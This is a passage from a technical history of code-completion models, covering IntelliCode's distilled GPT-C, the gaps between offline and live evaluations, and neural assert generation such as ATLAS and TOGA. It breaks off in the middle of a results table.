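The trial ran the model on servers, but the IntelliCode team had always intended it to run on the programmer's own machine, even offline. Obando recalls that in autumn 2020 GPT-C was accurate but too large and slow for this.

The team reduced its size by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher". If the teacher gives `mkdir` a probability of 0.6 and `makedirs` 0.3, the student trains towards both numbers, whereas ordinary training uses only the name that the original programmer typed. The students had fewer layers than the teacher and started from its weights. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues tested them on JavaScript and TypeScript:

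| Network | Parameters | Edit similarity | Time for 25 tokens, 15 partial lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 26 layers | 366 million | 84.1% | 2,700 ms |
| Student, 12 layers | 124 million | 79.3% | 1,000 ms |
| Student, 8 layers | 96 million | 78.0% | 600 ms |

The smallest network was 4.5 times faster than the teacher and lost about six points of similarity. Most of that loss had occurred at 12 layers, so removing another four lowered similarity only slightly more.

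Microsoft chose eight layers for the product. According to Microsoft's *Typing Less, Coding More* (2022), distillation reduced the model from about 370 to 200 megabytes, and 8-bit quantization reduced it to 80. The 370 figure is probably the number of parameters in millions, which would take up about 1.5 gigabytes as 32-bit weights. A new implementation of beam search made predictions another four times faster. At 80 megabytes, the model was still larger than the 50 megabytes the team had allowed for Pythia.

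A smaller model did not fix the faulty suggestions. Obando recalls that about half of the predictions needed minor corrections before the code would compile, and that early users were furious. The 93% result from the parser test did not reflect these errors, because a compiler also checks that names exist and types match.

The team therefore used compiler tools to check each prediction before showing it. A half-written program usually contains errors already, so the software had to work out which errors the prediction itself would add, including errors elsewhere in the file. It ignored a missing semicolon, which is easy to fix. For more serious errors, it cut the prediction off at the point of the error or discarded it. Obando recalled that the filter changed or removed about 40% of predictions and that the early users came to love the tool.

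The interface took several attempts. The team tried green squiggles under the suggestion, which Obando found hideous, before borrowing the grey text that Gmail's Smart Compose uses to complete sentences in emails. Users disagreed about which keys should control it, so the team chose Tab to accept a suggestion and Escape to dismiss it. Programmers could also type along with the grey text and backspace without losing it. If the ordinary completion menu was open, moving to another method in it produced a new prediction that began with that method. Obando's team also spent hundreds of hours designing for programmers with low vision and tested how voice software read the suggestions aloud.

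Early users strongly disliked suggestions of more than one line, and the team found that short ones took less effort to read. Short suggestions also save computing time because they need fewer tokens. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* reports that Meta's programmers also preferred one line at a time and rarely used a keyboard shortcut for longer suggestions.

Microsoft's later experiments with Copilot confirm that such choices can matter as much as the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that when the editor stopped bringing back suggestions a programmer had already ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22% with the same model. In another experiment, users of the new system dismissed 1.7% of grey-text suggestions and 5.3% of those in other formats, but the suggestions also differed in content.

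Whole-line completion for C# came out with Visual Studio 2022 in autumn 2021. By February 2022, an extension for Visual Studio Code offered it for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Obando believes this was the first GPT model in any product to run entirely on customers' machines. The claim is hard to confirm, because TabNine had promised a laptop version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 and later delivered one.

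GitHub Copilot had appeared a few months before the release. It ran a much larger model, Codex, in data centres and could write whole functions. Obando compares IntelliCode to a car and Copilot to a fighter jet. His engineers also helped build Copilot's version for Visual Studio, which used the same kind of grey text.

### Withdrawal from Visual Studio Code

Microsoft deprecated all four IntelliCode extensions for Visual Studio Code on November 12, 2025, according to Real Python. According to heise's *VS Code deactivates IntelliCode in favor of the paid Copilot*, the main extension had more than 60 million downloads, and its grey suggestions stopped working. Microsoft directed users to Copilot, which runs its models in the cloud.

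IntelliCode had been free and unlimited, whereas Copilot users had to subscribe after 2,000 free completions a month. In the 2020 trial, the editor showed a suggestion every 11 characters. At that rate, 2,000 suggestions would last for about 22,000 typed characters, or perhaps 600 lines of code. Copilot makes suggestions more often than that, so heise expected developers to reach the limit quickly.

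Users also lost a tool that worked offline and kept their code on their own machines, a feature Microsoft had advertised as "ensuring your private code stays private". Visual Studio Magazine's *The End of IntelliCode* describes Copilot as much more capable but notes the concerns of developers who relied on local processing. Visual Studio Code still lists valid names for free, but it no longer ranks them with IntelliCode's model.

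DevClass' *VS Code update brings agent overload, TypeScript 7 preview* suggests that Microsoft wanted to sell subscriptions. Computing costs can hardly have been the reason, because the model ran on users' computers. Microsoft would still have had to maintain the extensions, though.

C# programmers still have free whole-line completion in Visual Studio. According to Microsoft's *IntelliCode* documentation, the tool sends none of their code to the company. Python programmers no longer have IntelliCode in either editor. The unified model that Microsoft released for Copilot in 2026 is available only to paying customers, according to Microsoft's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

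Some local processing may return as part of Copilot. Jaloza announced in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (October 2026) that Copilot would soon choose between a model on the user's device and one in the cloud, depending on the task.

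## How completion models did on what developers actually typed

Microsoft's ranking network had about 20 points lower top-5 accuracy in developers' editors than on stored code, and programmers accepted only one in ten of GPT-C's suggestions. From 2019 on, several research groups recorded what developers completed in their editors and used the records to find out why models score lower in practice.

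### Hidden tokens in finished code

The usual benchmark takes a finished file, hides one token and scores the model on whether it predicts that token from the surrounding code. Take this short script:

```python
roster = load_roster("staff.txt")
for member in roster:
    print_badge(member)
archive(roster)
```

A token hidden at random may be a bracket, the word `in` or the last `roster`. The programmer probably typed all of these by hand and opened the completion menu only for `load_roster` and `print_badge`, whose exact names are easy to forget. The programmer may also have written the loop before the line above it. In that case, a model tested on the finished file can copy `roster` from a line that did not exist when the programmer typed the name in the loop.

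*Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets* (Aye, Kim and Li, 2020) lists three assumptions behind the use of finished code: that programmers write from left to right, that code they are still changing resembles finished code, and that the names they complete are a fair sample of the tokens in existing files.

The method is popular because any public file supplies thousands of test cases with known answers, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. Offline evaluation tests models on stored data, while online evaluation measures what developers accept as they work. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (Borst and Sobernig, 2026) reviewed research from 2017 to 2024 and found that offline evaluation was the most common kind and that researchers rarely reported tests with developers.

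### 15,245 completions from Visual Studio

*When Code Completion Fails* (Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues, 2019) used public recordings of 86 developers working on C# projects in Visual Studio, with about two weeks of data per developer. The recording software saved the state of the file whenever the completion menu opened. Of nearly 200,000 such events, 56% ended when the developer typed more letters to narrow the list, 20% when they cancelled, and 24% when they accepted a suggestion. Many records of accepted suggestions lacked the position or the chosen name, which left 15,245 usable completions by 66 developers.

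For comparison, the researchers hid other tokens at random in the same files, so the real and artificial gaps came from the same people and projects. Punctuation made up 57% of the random tokens but none of the real completions. Even when the researchers hid only identifiers, the artificial gaps differed from the real completions. Calls to library methods were about twice as common among the real completions as among the artificial gaps. Developers almost never completed names of simple values, such as the loop counter `i`, but these names made up 12% of the artificial gaps.

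Hellendoorn and colleagues tested three kinds of model:

- an n-gram model that looks at the previous five tokens, with and without caches of the developer's own code
- a recurrent network with 49 million parameters and a fixed vocabulary of about 76,000 tokens, with and without further training on the developer's files
- BMN#, a C# version of the system by Bruch and colleagues that searches example code for variables used in a similar way

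All three learned from 340 public C# repositories, although the n-gram model and the network used only a tenth of the files.

| Model, tested on real completions | MRR | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram model | 14.9% | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| n-gram model with caches | 43.5% | 32.7% | 56.5% |
| Recurrent network | 21.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% |
| Recurrent network, trained further on local files | 22.2% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
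| BMN#, on the 14% of cases it could handle | 40.7% | 30.7% | 54.6% |

The cached n-gram model had an MRR of 67.4% on artificial gaps for identifiers, 24 points higher than on real completions. Without caches, its MRR fell only from 15.8% on artificial gaps to 14.9% on real completions. The caches, which supply names from nearby code, were therefore much less useful for real completions, probably because a random gap often falls on a name that the file repeats many times, while developers more often want help with a name they have not just used.

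A more realistic mix of tokens would not fix the benchmark. For the cached n-gram model, method calls in artificial gaps were more than twice as easy to predict as those that developers completed. Even the identifiers right next to a real completion were easier on average.

Nearly half of the real completions were tokens that the recurrent network had not learned in training, and further training on local files could not add them to its vocabulary. Subword tokens address this problem, but Hellendoorn and colleagues did not test a network that used them. On the public library calls that BMN# could handle, the three kinds of model had similar MRRs, between 37% and 41%.

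An editor could hide suggestions that are likely to be wrong. When Hellendoorn and colleagues dropped suggestions that the cached n-gram model gave a probability below 10%, its precision rose to 94%, but its recall fell to 14%. The recurrent network's precision never exceeded about 23%, because it gave high probabilities mainly to trivial tokens.

### The slow completions

About half of the real completions were names from the developer's own project, and calls to the project's own methods alone made up more than a quarter. The cached n-gram model did worst on these calls, with an MRR of 31%, against 34% for calls to third-party libraries. The recurrent network reached only 7.3% on project names of all kinds, compared with 44% on names from C#'s core library.

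Public code contains thousands of examples of a popular library function, but a model can learn a project method like `print_badge` only from the project itself, which may contain one example, or none if the method is new. BMN# also requires the method's type to have appeared in its training data. It made suggestions for only 2.6% of calls to project methods, and those suggestions were all wrong.

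Developers also gave the models little input. They had typed no letters in more than half of their method completions, compared with 6% for local variables, which suggests that they often did not know the method's name. Visual Studio's own menu, which uses the project's types, ranked project methods better than library methods, so type information probably helps with project methods. The test may also have made project calls look harder to complete than they are, because the recordings contained only files that the developer had opened for editing or completion, which left the caches with less of the project than they would have in an editor.

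Half of completions took less than 0.93 seconds and 90% took less than 3.76 seconds, but the slowest 10% accounted for more than half the time developers spent with the menu open. Suppose nine completions take one second each and the tenth takes ten. A tool that gets only the nine quick ones right is 90% accurate, but the programmer spends more than half the time on the one it gets wrong.

On completions that took longer than about three seconds, the cached n-gram model's MRR was 19%, the score it would get if the right name were always about fifth in the list. The recurrent network reached 11%, and BMN# reached 24% on the cases it could handle. The models were good at saving keystrokes on names developers already had in mind but poor at helping them find a method they did not know.

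Duration is an imperfect measure of difficulty because a developer may leave the menu open while doing something else. In the researchers' regression, differences between developers explained more of the variation in duration than any other factor, but the type and length of the name also mattered. Method calls took longer than local variables.

### Training on accepted suggestions at Facebook

Aye and colleagues collected far more data, in three sets of code written in Hack, Facebook's dialect of PHP. One set contained nearly a million committed files, which programmers had finished and stored in the company's shared repository. Another contained 3.4 million suggestions that programmers had accepted in the editor, together with the code before each. The last contained 1.6 million snapshots of files, taken when programmers saved them. The researchers trained the same models on each set.

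| Model | Training data | Top-1, committed code | Top-1, logged completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | Committed code | 18.3% | 8.1% |
| n-gram | Logged completions | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Transformer, whole tokens | Committed code | 46.2% | 20.3% |
| Transformer, whole tokens | Snapshots | 32.3% | 19.3% |
| Transformer, whole tokens | Logged completions | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| Transformer, subword tokens | Committed code | 54.2% | 31.2% |
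| Transformer, subword tokens | Logged completions | 43.7% | 35.3% |

The whole-token transformer lost more than half its accuracy when the test changed from committed code to logged completions. Its vocabulary explains only a small part of the drop. The vocabulary lacked 27% of the hidden tokens in committed code and 34% of those in the logs, so if the model gets all of these wrong, its best possible score falls from 73% to 66%.

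Training on logged completions raised accuracy on them from 20.3% to 33.1%. Switching to subword tokens raised it to 31.2% without any logs, and adding logs to the subword model gained only four more points. A company that cannot record its users' completions can therefore get much of the benefit by splitting names into subwords.

Recency explains almost none of the logs' advantage. Programmers edited only 23% of the repository's files during the 90 days in which Aye and colleagues collected the completions, but a transformer trained only on recently edited committed files scored 20.6%, close to the 19.3% of the one trained on snapshots. Which names programmers complete seems to matter more. Accepted names averaged 14.3 characters, compared with 12.8 for identifiers in committed code, and fewer of them were local variables. Code in the editor also contains many more lines for debugging and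 logging.

The researchers then put the models into thousands of Facebook programmers' editors. Up to three of the model's suggestions appeared at the top of the menu, above an alphabetical list. Programmers using the whole-token transformer trained on committed code accepted an average of 18.1 suggestions a day, and those using the version trained on logs accepted 19.2, an increase of 6.2% (p = 0.04). The increase for the n-gram model was 5.7% (p = 0.094). Training on snapshots made no measurable difference.

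The p-values are probably too low because their calculation assumes that every day of every programmer is an independent observation, although someone who accepts many suggestions on Monday is likely to do so on Tuesday. The gain is also much smaller than the 63% relative increase in offline accuracy. A better first suggestion does not always lead to an additional acceptance, because when the first suggestion is wrong, a programmer can still find the right name further down the menu or type another letter to narrow the list.

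A follow-up study, *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined editor snapshots with logged completions. The researchers pretrained a transformer on the snapshots, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the logs, which were examples of the task itself. Top-1 accuracy was 36.3% with logs alone, 39.7% with snapshots alone and 41.9% with both. Snapshots did much better here than in the earlier study, possibly because the new ones recorded the cursor's position and therefore which part of the file the programmer was changing. In A/B tests, adding the snapshots to the logs increased accepted suggestions per day by 6.6%, and adding the logs to the snapshots increased them by 3.9%.

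Editor logs are most valuable when they are in the language programmers are using, but Zhou and colleagues found that other code can replace many of them. When a model had only 25,000 training examples from the editor, pretraining it on committed code raised its accuracy from 20.2% to 37.5%.

### Duplicated files

Aye and colleagues did not remove duplicated code from their data, so the 46.2% on committed code may itself be too high. As with DeepAPI, a model can score well by memorising code that is in both the training and test sets.

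*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured duplication in ten public datasets. The datasets' creators had already removed exact copies, so Allamanis looked for near-duplicates, files with largely the same names and literal values. These near-duplicates made up 20.7% of the files in the JavaScript benchmark that Li and colleagues used for their pointer network, 6.6% in the matching Python benchmark, and 68.7% in Concode, a collection of Java methods.

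Allamanis then trained a simple neural network on the JavaScript benchmark and tested it with and without files that also had a copy in the training set:

| Measure | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| MRR, identifiers | 0.224 | 0.136 |

Accuracy on identifiers was twice as high with duplicates. The score of a mixed test set is a weighted average of the accuracy on new files and on copied ones:

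$$a = (1-q)\,a_{\text{new}} + q\,a_{\text{copied}}$$

Here q is the copied share of the test set, about 24% for this benchmark by Allamanis's estimates. With a = 17.7% and an accuracy of 8.6% on new files, the network must have correctly predicted roughly 46% of the identifiers in copied files. Punctuation is easy to predict in any file, so copies raise the overall score much less than the identifier score.

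Duplicates also inflated scores more for larger networks, because these can memorise more. A benchmark with duplicates can therefore make a large model look better than a small one even when the two would perform equally well on new code. In one Java dataset, splitting by project reduced the expected share of test files with a copy in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%.

Programmers paste copied code rather than retyping it, so duplicates should matter less for logged completions. Part of the fall from 46.2% to 20.3% at Facebook may therefore come from duplicates inflating the first figure. This objection hardly applies to the study by Hellendoorn and colleagues. If their training data had contained many copies of the developers' files, the n-gram model without caches should have done much better on random gaps than on real completions, and it did not.

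### What usage logs leave out

Logs of accepted suggestions are also biased, because they contain only names the existing tool offered. If a developer wanted `print_badge` and Visual Studio did not list it, the developer cancelled or kept typing, and the log did not record the right answer. Hellendoorn and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as absolute measures of accuracy. They expect that names Visual Studio failed to offer would also be hard for their models to predict, since the models and Visual Studio tended to do well on the same completions. If so, the models would score even lower on a complete record.

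The editor also determines what kinds of token can appear. Zhou and colleagues point out that completion menus commonly leave out punctuation, literal values and the names of new variables. Programmers using such a menu complete only identifiers, so we can't tell from the logs whether they would accept a whole line from a tool like GPT-C. The order of the menu may also matter. If people tend to pick names near the top, a model trained on their choices will partly learn the old ranking.

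JetBrains, which makes the PyCharm editor, reduced this dependence on acceptance. In *All You Need Is Logs*, Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues (2022) also counted a name as the right answer if the developer typed it in full while it was in the menu. With the editor's older, hand-written ranking rules, this happened in 42% of completion sessions, while developers selected a suggestion in 25%. The researchers still had to leave out sessions in which the name was not in the menu.

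A small decision-tree model trained on the logs put the right name first in 87.0% of the recorded lists, compared with 76.1% for the older rules. The model also did better in an A/B test with 477 users, where the average number of characters typed per completion fell from 2.07 to 1.83. Calls to library and project methods remained the weakest category.

### Code4Me and whole lines

For *Language Models for Code Completion* (2024), Izadi, Katzy and colleagues released Code4Me, a free extension for Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors that completed lines with three public transformers, InCoder, UniXcoder and CodeGPT. Thirty seconds after each request, the extension recorded what the line had become, so the evaluation did not depend on developers accepting suggestions. Over about a year, 1,203 people used it, and the researchers evaluated more than 600,000 completions in twelve languages.

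Izadi and colleagues scored the suggestions with ROUGE-L, which measures how many tokens the suggestion and the final line share in the same order. If each name and bracket is one token, `rmdir(backup)` and `mkdir(backup)` share three of four tokens and score 75. InCoder scored at most 40 in any language in live use, but over 60 in its best language on stored code. The other two models exceeded 30 in only two languages in live use, but in every language on stored code. The researchers had removed repositories in the models' training data from the stored code, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

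They also tried to make the offline test more realistic by starting each gap where Code4Me would have made a suggestion, such as after `return` or an opening bracket. The scores were still far too high. Finished files probably contain more useful context than files still being written. The offline test did rank the three models correctly, much as Pythia's lead on stored code had carried over to its A/B test. It was less reliable for details. For example, the models did very well after `>` on stored code but not in live use.

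Developers accepted 4.9% of the suggestions, about half of GPT-C's rate. By then, Code4Me was competing with Copilot and other tools in the same editor. The researchers examined 1,690 requests by hand to find out what went wrong. In 52% of them, the developer already had code to the right of the cursor, and in 21% a correct completion would have had to change that code. UniXcoder and CodeGPT used only the code to the left of the cursor.

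The researchers attributed 66% of the failures to the models, most often because of a wrong variable, function or literal value. Another 24% came from how the tool was used, such as requesting a completion in the middle of a name. In the remaining 9%, the developer overrode an acceptable suggestion. These included 605 predictions that developers did not accept even though they exactly matched the final code, so the acceptance rate understates how often a model is right. Offline scores, however, overstate how well a model works in an editor.

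### Offline and live tests since 2025

Later offline tests reproduce more of the conditions in an editor. JetBrains' benchmark in *Mellum* (2025) gathers context from the project with the same methods as the product, and its designers checked their measures against people's ratings of each completion's usefulness. But some live measures have no exact offline counterpart. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses the share of all written code that came from completions. Each suggestion affects what the developer does next, so the share under another model cannot be calculated from stored code.

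A recent Copilot comparison shows that a model can do better on programming exercises but worse with users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a model that replaced two others, one for edits and one for completions. On exercises with several lines removed, 82.3% of the new model's answers passed the unit tests, compared with 75.9% for the old editing model. In an A/B test with the same editor settings, however, users of the new model kept 13% less suggested text after 30 seconds and dismissed 12% more suggestions.

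The live test compared the new model with both old ones together, while the exercises compared it with the editing model alone, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But the exercises did not show the loss seen in the live test. After the team changed when and how the editor showed suggestions, the loss of kept text shrank to 3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

The team also built an offline test from logs that include rejected suggestions and moments when the old model had suggested nothing. A language model judges each new suggestion given what the user did at the time. This recovers some information missing from logs of accepted completions, but the team still ran A/B tests on 24 candidate models during the project. When Microsoft's developers used the tool themselves, they noticed that some candidates inserted correct code a line or more away from where it belonged,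 which neither the offline tests nor the A/B tests had revealed. They added such cases to a set of 19 examples that later candidates had to go through before wider testing.

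## ATLAS: predicting the assert statement of a unit test

Completion tools suggest whatever a programmer might type next. ATLAS, a research system from 2020, predicts only one kind of line: the assert statement of a unit test. A unit test begins with a prefix, which creates some objects and calls the method to be checked, known as the focal method. The assert then states the expected result, and the test fails if the program gives another. Dinella, Ryan and colleagues (2021) use a test like this one as an example in *TOGA*. It checks a stack, a list from which a program removes the newest item first:

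```java
public void testPop() {
    Stack<Integer> s = new Stack<>();
    s.push(2);
    s.pop();
    assertTrue(s.isEmpty());
}
```

A tool can easily run this code to find out whether the stack is empty at the end, but not whether it should be, because that depends on what the developer wanted `pop` to do. Researchers call a source of right answers a test oracle, and the difficulty of producing one automatically is the oracle problem.

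### Tests that preserve a bug

EvoSuite and Randoop, two widely used Java test generators, are good at writing prefixes. EvoSuite uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of tests and keeps those that run more of the program's code. Randoop builds sequences of random method calls and uses the outcome of each sequence to decide whether to extend it.

EvoSuite bases its asserts on what the program currently does. *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (Watson, Tufano and colleagues, 2020) explains that EvoSuite creates mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate fault, and looks for a few asserts that detect as many of them as possible. Randoop also checks general rules that correct code should obey, and it treats some crashes as errors.

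Suppose `pop` has a bug and does nothing. The stack still contains an item after the call, so EvoSuite writes `assertFalse(s.isEmpty())`. This test passes until somebody fixes the bug, then fails. Randoop finds no error either, because nothing crashes. Asserts that record current behaviour help with regression testing, which checks that later changes do not break working code, but they cannot reveal a wrong result that is already there.

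Watson and colleagues cite an industrial study with 25 real faults, of which EvoSuite detected 56% and Randoop 38%. Better asserts would have exposed nearly half of the faults the tools missed. Developers in that study found hand-written asserts "meaningful and useful unlike the generated ones".

### Pairing each assert with a method

Watson and colleagues trained ATLAS on asserts that developers had written, hoping it would learn what developers expect of their code. They searched 9,275 Java projects on GitHub that used JUnit 4, a popular testing framework. They kept only tests with a single assert so they could treat the whole test as the assert's context.

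To find the focal method, Watson and colleagues took the last of the project's own methods that the test called before the assert. If the assert itself contained a call, they took the method called there instead. This rule gives the network a hint, because it uses the line that the network has to predict. They argue that a developer would know which method to test and could supply it.

The ATLAS dataset started with about 750,000 tests. Filtering removed about 2,500 that were longer than 1,000 tokens and another 280,000 whose assert contained a token that was neither among the 1,000 most frequent ones nor in the test or focal method. Removing duplicates left 188,154 pairs, so more than half of the tests that passed the filters must have been duplicates.

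### From Java code to placeholders and back

The 1,000 most frequent tokens are a tiny part of the 695,433 distinct tokens in the data. Watson and colleagues tried two ways of handling the rest. One network took raw code as input and had a copy mechanism for rare names. The other took abstracted code, in which a program had replaced each rare token with its type and a number.

One of their examples tests a class called `NamedValue`. The input is the test without its assert, followed by the focal method, `getName`:

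```java
testName() {
    NamedValue namedValue = new NamedValue();
    namedValue.setName(NamedValueTest.NAME);
    // missing assert
}
getName() { return name; }
```

After abstraction, it looks like this:

```java
METHOD_0() {
    IDENT_2 IDENT_3 = new METHOD_1();
    IDENT_3.setName(IDENT_4.IDENT_5);
    // missing assert
}
getName() { return name; }
```

(The package name in front of each class, which contains `IDENT_0` and `IDENT_1`, is left out here.) The numbering restarts for every pair, so about 100 placeholders are enough for the whole dataset. `setName`, `getName` and `name` stay as they are because they are among the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Keeping frequent tokens also lets the network produce values that occur only in the assert. If every number became a placeholder, an assert that expects 2 would contain a placeholder that the program could translate back only if 2 also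 occurred in the input.

The encoder is an LSTM that reads the input in both directions, and the decoder is a two-layer LSTM with attention. For this input, the decoder produces `assertEquals(IDENT_4.IDENT_5, IDENT_3.getName())`, one token at a time. The program then looks up the placeholders and restores the names:

```java
assertEquals(NamedValueTest.NAME, namedValue.getName());
```

This is exactly what the developer wrote. The test stores a name in the object, and the assert checks that `getName` returns it. The abstract network needs no copy mechanism, because every placeholder is in its vocabulary and `IDENT_4` refers to a particular name in the input.

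### Raw and abstracted code

Watson and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it was identical to the developer's assert. They used beam search to produce up to 50 guesses:

| Guesses allowed | Raw code with copying | Abstracted code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 24.7% | 55.7% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 65.3% |

The abstract model's first guess was right almost twice as often as the raw model's. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the placeholders, which show whether a rare token is a method or a variable, unlike a single "unknown" marker. Of the raw model's 3,323 correct first guesses, 884 depended on copying.

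The abstract model's first guess was correct for 4,968 of the 15,810 test examples. Always guessing the most frequent assert in the data was correct for only 455, so the model was not simply repeating common asserts. It produced five guesses in 0.14 seconds on a consumer graphics card, which is fast enough for suggestions in an editor.

Both models' first guesses were correct for only 117 of the same asserts. Watson and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned different patterns, but the way they divided the data may explain it better. If they split the raw and abstracted datasets separately, an example in the raw test set had only about an 8% chance of also being in the abstract one. About 280 of the raw model's correct guesses would then have been in both test sets, and the abstract model would have got 117 of these right, or 42%. That is higher than its overall accuracy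 of 31%, so the models may have succeeded on similar examples.

The abstract model matched 52% of the `assertNotNull` statements, which check only that a result exists. It matched 32% of the `assertEquals` statements, which need a specific expected value, and 17% of the `assertThat` statements, which can combine several conditions.

Watson and colleagues report that changing one token would have corrected 23.6% of the wrong predictions, and changing up to three would have corrected half. (They attribute these figures to the abstract model, but the 23.6% fits the raw model's number of errors.) A one-token error can still reverse what a test checks, since `assertTrue` and `assertFalse` differ by only one token.

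### What an exact match misses

Exact match counts some good asserts as errors. For example, if the developer wrote `assertTrue(status == 0)`, the equivalent `assertEquals(0, status)` is marked wrong. Watson and colleagues examined 100 predictions that didn't match the developer's assert and found 10 of them acceptable. They had drawn equal numbers from four levels of similarity to the developer's assert, so 10% is not an estimate of the acceptable share among all mismatches.

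One of ATLAS's acceptable guesses is debatable. The developer had written `assertEquals("Blablabla", result)`, and ATLAS proposed `assertSame(input, result)`, where `input` contained the same text. Watson and colleagues considered ATLAS's version easier to maintain. But `assertSame` requires both names to refer to the same object in memory, so it would fail if the method correctly returned a new string with the same text.

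Exact match also gives a model full credit for reproducing a developer's assert that checks almost nothing or is wrong. The review *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) makes the same objection to later systems.

Another problem is that tests in published projects usually pass, so in most of ATLAS's examples the focal method does what the developer wanted. A network can therefore score well by predicting what the code does, which EvoSuite determines by running it. Given the faulty `pop`, such a network might also predict that the stack is not empty. Watson and colleagues did not run the predicted asserts or compare them with EvoSuite's, partly because getting thousands of open-source projects to compile is hard.

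### A pretrained transformer doubles the score

In September 2020, Tufano, Drain and colleagues (2020) published *Generating Accurate Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases using Pretrained Transformers*. They used a transformer with 400 million parameters, about 100 times as many as ATLAS. Before training it on the ATLAS data, they pretrained it on English text, Java code or both. The table shows results for the raw code:

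| Model | Correct on first guess | Correct within five |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, raw code | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 37.8% | 50.6% |
| Transformer, pretrained on Java | 59.4% | 74.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained on English | 60.8% | 75.7% |
| Transformer, pretrained on both | 62.5% | 77.9% |

Tufano and colleagues themselves give 26.4% for ATLAS, but this figure is the abstract model's correct guesses divided by the size of the larger raw test set. The 17.7% is well supported, because *ReAssert* (2020) describes a reimplementation that produced the same number of matches, 3,323. A different transformer in that study reached 28%.

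Pretraining on English alone helped slightly more than pretraining on Java alone, probably because names such as `getName` consist of English words. The Java code used for pretraining came from GitHub, like the test examples, and may have included some of them. Such overlap cannot explain much of the gain, because the model pretrained only on books, Wikipedia and news scored within two points of the best one.

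Leaving out the focal method lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The model could therefore predict many asserts from the test alone, perhaps because the prefix often contains the expected value.

### Tests from unfamiliar projects

Both systems trained and tested on examples from the same projects. *CONTEST* (Villmow, Depoix and Ulges, 2021) examined how much this matters and introduced a dataset of 365,450 Java tests. Its transformer, which had no pretraining, also took as input the methods that the test and the focal method call. For example, a counter's `inc` method may call another method that stops it at 255, and without that method's code a model has no way of predicting the limit. Adding this code raised the BLEU score from 27.5 to 37.6.

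The model scored 36.5 when Villmow and colleagues divided the tests at random, and 15.4 when they kept every project entirely in either the training set or the test set. They caution that the two scores come from different test sets and are not directly comparable. Still, the 21-point gap suggests that much of the higher score came from coding habits and names the model had seen in the same projects during training. Developers usually want such a tool to work on projects that were not in its training data.

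Later work on the ATLAS data also found that similar tests recur. In *Revisiting and Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed a system that searches the training set for the most similar test and reuses its assert, sometimes with changes. The system uses ATLAS only if the retrieved assert seems unsuitable. The combined system was more accurate than ATLAS alone, and on an enlarged dataset it took 80% of its asserts from the search. Of the correct asserts from the search, 92% were unedited copies.

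The enlarged dataset includes 108,660 examples that the original filter removed because they contained unknown tokens. Sun and colleagues consider the filtered data too easy, since developers do write asserts with such tokens. ATLAS's 31% result applies only to examples it could solve with its vocabulary.

### TOGA looks for real bugs

TOGA, by Dinella and colleagues, avoids one cause of repeated bugs by not using the body of the focal method. It uses the method's name, parameters and documentation, and a test prefix from EvoSuite. One transformer first predicts whether the prefix should cause an exception, Java's signal for an error. If not, a program fills in a few templates, such as `assertTrue` or `assertEquals`, with frequent values and values from the test. A second transformer then selects the most plausible assert, or none if its confidence is too low.

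On the ATLAS data, TOGA matched 69% of the developers' asserts, compared with 62% for the pretrained transformer. Dinella and colleagues then used Defects4J, a collection of 835 real Java bugs, each with a faulty and a repaired version of the program. A test finds a bug if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. EvoSuite's prefixes reached 120 of the bugs, and TOGA found 57. In one, a table's item count was still 1 after the program added an item and removed it. EvoSuite's assert expected 1, while TOGA's correctly expected 0.

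The pretrained transformer found only six bugs, and 34% of its asserts could run. TOGA's accuracy also fell sharply on these tests, to 31 correct asserts out of 229. Accuracy at reproducing developers' asserts was therefore a poor predictor of success at finding bugs with generated tests.

### False alarms on retesting

Hossain, Filieri and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023) and found the same 57 bugs. However, 38 of them made the program throw an unexpected exception, which fails a JUnit test even without an assert. TOGA's asserts found 14, and its exception predictions found the other five.

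Hossain and colleagues then ran TOGA on 25 other Java systems, using versions with no known faults. Of the 62,920 asserts it produced, 47% failed on this correct code. The failure rate was 74% for `assertEquals`, where almost all the wrong asserts expected 0 or 1, two of the most common values in the training data. It was only 10% for `assertNotNull`, but that assert detects few faults.

The researchers also inserted 51,385 artificial faults. EvoSuite's asserts caught 9,814 that had not already caused an exception, and TOGA's caught only 105 that EvoSuite had missed. This comparison favours EvoSuite, because EvoSuite had recorded the correct behaviour before the researchers inserted the faults. It shows that TOGA adds little to regression testing, but it does not show how the tools compare on bugs already in the code when the tests are generated.

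Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested that situation in *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*. In the original experiment, EvoSuite had generated its prefixes from the repaired programs, which a developer looking for a bug does not have. The repaired code can lead EvoSuite straight to the behaviour that the bug affects. When Liu and colleagues used the faulty programs instead, the number of bugs found fell from an average of 104 to 64. (Both figures exceed 57 partly because they had corrected an error that discarded valid tests.)

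They compared TOGA with simply running the prefixes and reporting every exception:

| Average of ten runs | Bugs found | Failing tests that revealed a bug | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
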